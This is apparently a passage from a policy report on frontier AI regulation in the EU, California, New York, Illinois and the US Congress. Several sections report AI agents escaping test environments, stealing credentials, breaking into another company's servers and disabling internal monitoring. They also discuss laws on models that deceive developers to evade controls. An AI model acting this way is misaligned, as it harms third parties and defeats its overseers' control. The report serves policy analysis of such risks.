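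A panel of 60 independent experts makes up some of the shortfall. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Act bars them from having ties to AI developers. They advise on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk. They can also formally warn the AI Office about a model, which can lead to an evaluation or a systemic-risk designation. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

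Having experts does not guarantee the AI Office access to a model. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, AFP reported, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Virkkunen had pointed out in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that access would become mandatory from August 2026, but this duty helps less if the developer's own government forbids it to comply. The Commission could then keep the model off the European market, which would protect Europeans from its misuse by customers but not from attacks launched elsewhere.

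### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU amended the AI Act again in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, the part of the law closest to the original 2021 bill. Companies that sell AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than before. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline moved by a year to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that the package also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

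The Omnibus did not change the timetable for models. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 stayed in force, and the Commission received its enforcement powers on the planned date. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. According to Mondaq's article, the office can inspect such a company's premises and interview people there.

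The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, are in force, while many of the rules that the Commission drafted first are not. This delay matters little for severe risks from frontier models, but it matters more to someone who loses a job opportunity because of faulty hiring software built on one of those models. The model's developer already has duties regarding the model, but the seller of the hiring software does not yet have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

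### Did ChatGPT make the law obsolete?

Critics say ChatGPT surprised the Act's drafters and proved that regulators always lag behind. Uuk replies that the negotiators filled a gap they already knew about. The timing supports him, since the negotiators agreed on rules for models 373 days after ChatGPT's release.

But the Commission could not enforce those rules for another 968 days. About 72% of the delay between ChatGPT and enforcement came after politicians had agreed on what to do. Formal approval took about eight months, and the rest was the phase-in that the Act prescribed. The critics are right that the delay was long but wrong about its cause. Officials did need some of the time after the agreement to write the Code and recruit staff.

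How well the EU has adapted its rules is harder to judge. The rules listed loss of control and cyberattacks as risks before any developer had reported an agent breaking into another company, and the Commission received incident reports in July 2026 because the law already required them. The drafters were less successful at anticipating where the danger would arise. They tied most duties to putting a model on the market, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests before release. The Commission can update the Code to ask for safer tests, but only a court or a new law can settle whether the Act covers testing before release.

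### How hard to enforce

Campaigners want the Commission to use its stronger powers soon. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, arguing that the system's credibility depended on penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

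A second open letter went to the heads of the EU's governments in November. Its supporters included The Future Society, two other nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Uuk's newsletter. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market bans and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is perhaps their best argument, because a developer could avoid Article 55 altogether by understating its training compute.

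Industry is divided over the rules. Meta objects to the Code, while the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Small firms often build on the big developers' models, so they have reason to want those models to be safe and well documented. Antonija Vojnović, a compliance manager at the security company Span, told Help Net Security in May that awareness of how AI tools handle data may matter more than the rules.

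The American government is the more serious obstacle. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the developers the Commission would want to examine first are American. A large fine under the AI Act could therefore provoke retaliation that hurts European exporters in unrelated industries, and Commission officials have to consider this risk even if the breach is clear.

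The Commission also has a legal reason to wait before imposing fines. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and if the Commission lost an early case about testing, the judgment could narrow the Act for years. Evaluating a model carries less of that risk. It would give the AI Office its own evidence and show developers that their reports can be checked, without accusing anyone of a breach. The Commission announced no evaluations in the four months after 2 August, although its procedure for them had been in force since the second week of that period.

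## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

By autumn 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress had passed none. California's choices mattered most because many leading developers are based there. Its legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York and Illinois then adopted laws similar to California's.

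### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

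Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the plan. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

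Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI system that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

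From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. These incidents included theft of a model's weights, a failure of controls, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

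The attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations under the law.

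### The arguments and the veto

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, names three provisions that critics attacked: the new liability for harms, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. The bill's text clearly supported the complaint about liability, because it required a developer to take reasonable care that copies of its model, including those that other people had modified, did not cause critical harm. A company that publishes its weights cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards, so it might have had to answer in court for copies it no longer controlled. The bill limited this risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but publishing the weights of a very powerful model would still have become legally riskier.

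Critics also feared that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine development and miss smaller models that were just as capable, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised in an earlier analysis, from July. This was only partly fair, because the bill required a state agency to revise the compute figures every year from 2027. But the agency could not replace compute with another measure, and the $100 million floor could rise only with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a model above 10²⁶ operations might in time have cost too little to be covered.

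Supporters answered that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and that the $100 million threshold spared universities and start-ups. Sixteen companies had promised that May to publish safety frameworks, so the bill partly required them to keep that promise and accept consequences if they failed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had jointly called for stronger government oversight of AI, backed the bill.

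Most of the industry opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported staunch resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

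Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep pace with them.

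Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

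Newsom's point about smaller models is a sound objection to relying on compute alone. His point about settings is weaker, because rules based on where a model is used have the same gap that EU negotiators found in their 2021 draft.

### SB 53: publish a plan and keep to it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the report's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener wrote these into a new bill, SB 53, which the newsletter calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

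The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's briefing written before he signed, noted that analysts expected the bill to survive because it called for standard disclosures instead of engineering requirements.

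SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, has three further duties:

- It must publish a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework, and review it every year.
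- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of those risks.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that the frameworks must address national and international standards, outside assessment, company governance and the security of unreleased weights. The state doesn't set a level of safety for any of these. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A weak framework satisfies the bill if the company publishes and follows it. The company can also weaken a strong framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

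Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (BillTrack50). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be €15 million.

SB 53 was an odd bill for Newsom to sign, given his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, and its revenue test limits its main duties to the richest companies. It takes no more account of where a model is used than SB 1047 did. It is also harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes that legislators must then pass. The biggest change was in how much companies had to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal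 Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Not every change to SB 53 during 2025 favoured the industry. An earlier version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries. But late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 1047 would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, whereas SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming must rely on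 California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. Both bills aimed to prevent harms involving dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, according to Stateline's September article *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). But the New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

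Governor Kathy Hochul had still not acted on the bill in mid-October, when the technology trade group CCIA published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). She signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's law. New York governors often sign bills on such terms, and the legislature passes the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year. The amendments of early 2026 replaced the spending test with SB 53's revenue test of $500 million, removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the law's start date to 1 January 2027.

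New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. It also created a frontier AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long experience examining large companies.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on computing | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue |
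| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

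Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It shares the California and New York laws' core requirements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Unlike the other two, the Illinois law also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits were among the provisions California lost with SB 1047, which would have required them two years earlier.

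Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects the three states to shape national policy even without Congress, because they have large economies and developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Developers can hardly train a separate model for each state, so the audits in Illinois could matter well beyond the state.

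### SB 53's first year

The most detailed study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose what they know produces the evidence for better rules later.

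California's law produced little public information in its first year. Large developers had to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic released its own in December 2025, before the law took effect. But the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. They go to the governor and legislators, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026 or whether officials acted on them.

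Quarterly totals of reported incidents would have let legislators see much sooner whether the reporting duty was working. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, and some details of an incident could help an attacker, but neither is a reason to withhold a simple count.

Singer and colleagues consider basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident information. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, all of which have an interest in the answers. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and another contributor also worked on the report that inspired SB 53, so the criticism comes from people who favour its approach.

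Verification has been the weak part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in November 2025 that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 gives the state nothing like the European Commission's power to examine a model itself.

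California Attorney General Rob Bonta used much older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleged that the company's poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

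OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single breach of SB 53, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter far more, but the court must first accept that careless testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

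### Why the July break-in fell outside the law

California told the public that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, Pho writes. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
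- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

In the first serious loss of control, the agents stole credentials and entered another company's servers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Legislators had written the definition around injured people, and only its deception branch might have applied. That branch concerns a model's behaviour towards its own developer, and a company can dispute whether an incident raised the risk of catastrophe.

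SB 1047's definition would have fitted the break-in better, because it covered unrequested autonomous behaviour and the failure of controls and did not require an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A 72-hour deadline might have changed little for the Hugging Face attack itself, as OpenAI announced it publicly on 21 July. But *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack. If those escapes had counted as incidents, the state could have heard about the problem before the agents reached another company.

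Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI, which had fought California's legislation, asked the state on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development so that models cannot get around internal controls.

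OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack but leaves out an agent that disables monitoring inside its own developer. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says its agents did that too. A law using OpenAI's definition would, like SB 53, be too closely fitted to one kind of accident.

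### Auditors and a plan that returns to SB 1047

On 9 September Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI companies, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register with California's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their judgement, and they must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

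Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, but an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. California has thus regulated auditors before creating much demand for them, whereas Illinois requires audits from 2028, a year before California's registration was due to begin. Newsom narrowed this gap on 18 September with an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

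The order also asked experts how to strengthen the state's laws, and their recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the main ones were that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training through to use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. One of the four outside advisers was Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

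Wiblin gives more detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people towards careers in AI safety, and he strongly supports the plan. Developers would have to report most incidents within two days instead of 15, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also tell the state every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research.

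Much of this revives SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, including outside audits, shutdown plans and reports of autonomous behaviour. It goes further in some respects, since SB 1047 would not have let officials order a shutdown without going to court.

The plan is not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin notes, however, that Becerra did not mention the cap on self-improvement when he welcomed the report. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 409 days after the recommendations appeared. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would grow about ninefold in that time. Two other routes could be faster. An urgency law would apply at once but needs two-thirds of both houses, while a law from a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about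 three months after the session ends.

### How much the states achieved

The states' speed is an achievement. California went from a veto to a signed law in a year, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release and seven months before the European Commission could fine a model developer. The veto caused less delay than one might think, because the strictest parts of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, were its audits and penalties for harm, and these were due to begin on the same day. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and two have since followed it. Congress produced only drafts over the same period, with the same evidence available.

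Critics reply that the states moved quickly because they required so little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, giving up provisions on safety and liability. California's final text left out the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large penalties, all of which would have changed how companies worked. It did include published frameworks, which the biggest developers had already promised.

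The American Enterprise Institute gives the best defence of this outcome. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and a way to hold developers to safety commitments. This is partly right, because a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty. The confidential reports on internal use were also new, and go further than most companies' earlier promises. But transparency rules need to be built on, and California did almost nothing further between September 2025 and the break-in.

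The critics are closer to the truth about what the laws of 2025 required. Those laws relied on companies' own standards and definitions of danger, so when a danger arose that fell outside them, the state had no report and no specific rule to enforce. But the laws also gave California an office that receives incident reports, a list of covered companies' published plans and a definition that legislators can amend. This is a much easier starting point than in 2024, when the state had no frontier AI law, though Newsom proposed using it only after a break-in at another company.

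## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

While California, New York and Illinois were writing frontier AI laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI, or at least from regulating how companies build it. Between May 2025 and July 2026 they tried two bills in Congress, an executive order, a White House proposal and a statement from a federal agency, none of which overrode a state law. A bipartisan House bill instead proposed federal duties for developers in exchange for some limits on states' power to add more.

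### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly preempt, or override, state law by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. If a statute does not mention state law, courts may still find that it implicitly preempts state law. They do so when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law interferes with the purpose of the federal one, or when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

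The president has no general power to cancel a state law. An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue a state, but they must show that the state's law violates a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no law on the safety of AI models, so a state law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks is unlikely to conflict with a federal statute. A company can also argue that a state law restricts free speech or unduly burdens trade between states, but courts would have to decide such claims one law at a time.

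Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A moratorium stops states from passing or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period, even if no federal rule replaces them. A ceiling sets a federal rule and forbids states to go further, while a floor sets a federal rule but allows stricter state laws. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, that rule would override California's 15-day deadline whether it was a ceiling or a floor. A state could require reports within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Under a moratorium, there might be no deadline.

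### Two defeats in 2025

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The package was a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, so senators recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

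*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. But the bill needs votes from both parties, and Congress left the language out.

### The executive order and the suits against Colorado

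Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some of their funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending internet service. They would lose only the money left after paying for their networks.

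Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He was right that the order did not by itself void any state law. The threat to broadband money could also be challenged, because Congress normally sets the conditions on federal grants. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Separately, Broadband Breakfast reported that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws.

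The order did not deter every state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its frontier law the following year. Utah's bill failed after the White House wrote to the state senate, but that was a Republican administration putting political pressure on a Republican legislature.

Colorado is the harder case to judge. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was not aimed at frontier AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

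The suits may have hastened the change, but Polis had signed the 2024 act reluctantly and asked legislators to revise it, and they had already postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Either way, the administration got a weaker law in Colorado without winning a ruling it could use against other states.

### A proposal and a policy statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking it to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the framework and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC thought it protected people too little.

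Trump's December order had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers would force its developer to violate that ban. On 1 July 2026 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Polis had signed an act replacing the Colorado law on 14 May.

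A policy statement tells the public how an agency interprets the law, but courts need not agree. The FTC must also find the conflict with state law in a general ban on deception, because Congress has never enacted a regulatory scheme for AI. EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

### A bill that pairs duties with preemption

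On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers that build the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to the developers' records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could have cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

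DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes how much the drafters borrowed from the three state laws. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have licensed the auditors and received the incident reports. The draft protected both employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting "AI violations". But it defined these as breaches of federal law, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal practice might have had no protection.

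In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Dean Ball had already proposed pairing transparency with a three-year pause on state laws, or "national learning period," in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

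Accounts differ on what the draft would have done to existing state laws. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) describes a ban on both passing and enforcing such laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's. It also quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, saying that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who opposed the freeze expected companies to use the clause in court against state laws it was not meant to cover.

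The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the draft, and on 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill keeps the outside audits and scales a developer's duties to its size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls the auditors the bill's core feature. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" that meet technical standards and are independent of the developers they assess. The government could then draw on specialists it could not easily hire itself.

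The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and bars other federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds. A developer could seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for wilful violations. No state frontier law in force in 2026 contains such an emergency power.

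Much of this depends on a proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, oversee the auditors and write the necessary regulations within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office only through one line in its definitions. The deadline also looks optimistic, since the Commerce Department took 317 days to propose a much simpler reporting rule under Biden's order.

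### From a ceiling to a floor

The July bill would take less power from the states than the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption of state law went too far, but endorsed the July bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
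| June draft | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use of AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Trahan's version, November | Laws in those areas that are weaker than the federal one | All of the above, and more protective laws on developers |

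Because of the word "new" in the July bill, states could apparently have kept their existing frontier laws but not added to them. Several recommendations that California's experts made on 18 November, such as reporting incidents within two days and mandatory independent testing, would have fallen in the barred areas. California would have been unable to fix the gap in its law that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed months earlier.

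On 19 November, the day after the California report, Trahan published an outline that replaces this ceiling with floor preemption. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

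The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further step by 9 September, and there was no vote in early December either. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which her party will control. At a discussion in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected some movement in Congress but doubted that a law would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

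### One rule or many

Supporters of a single federal rule usually argue that it would reduce costs. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The figure does not measure what companies pay to comply with different state laws.

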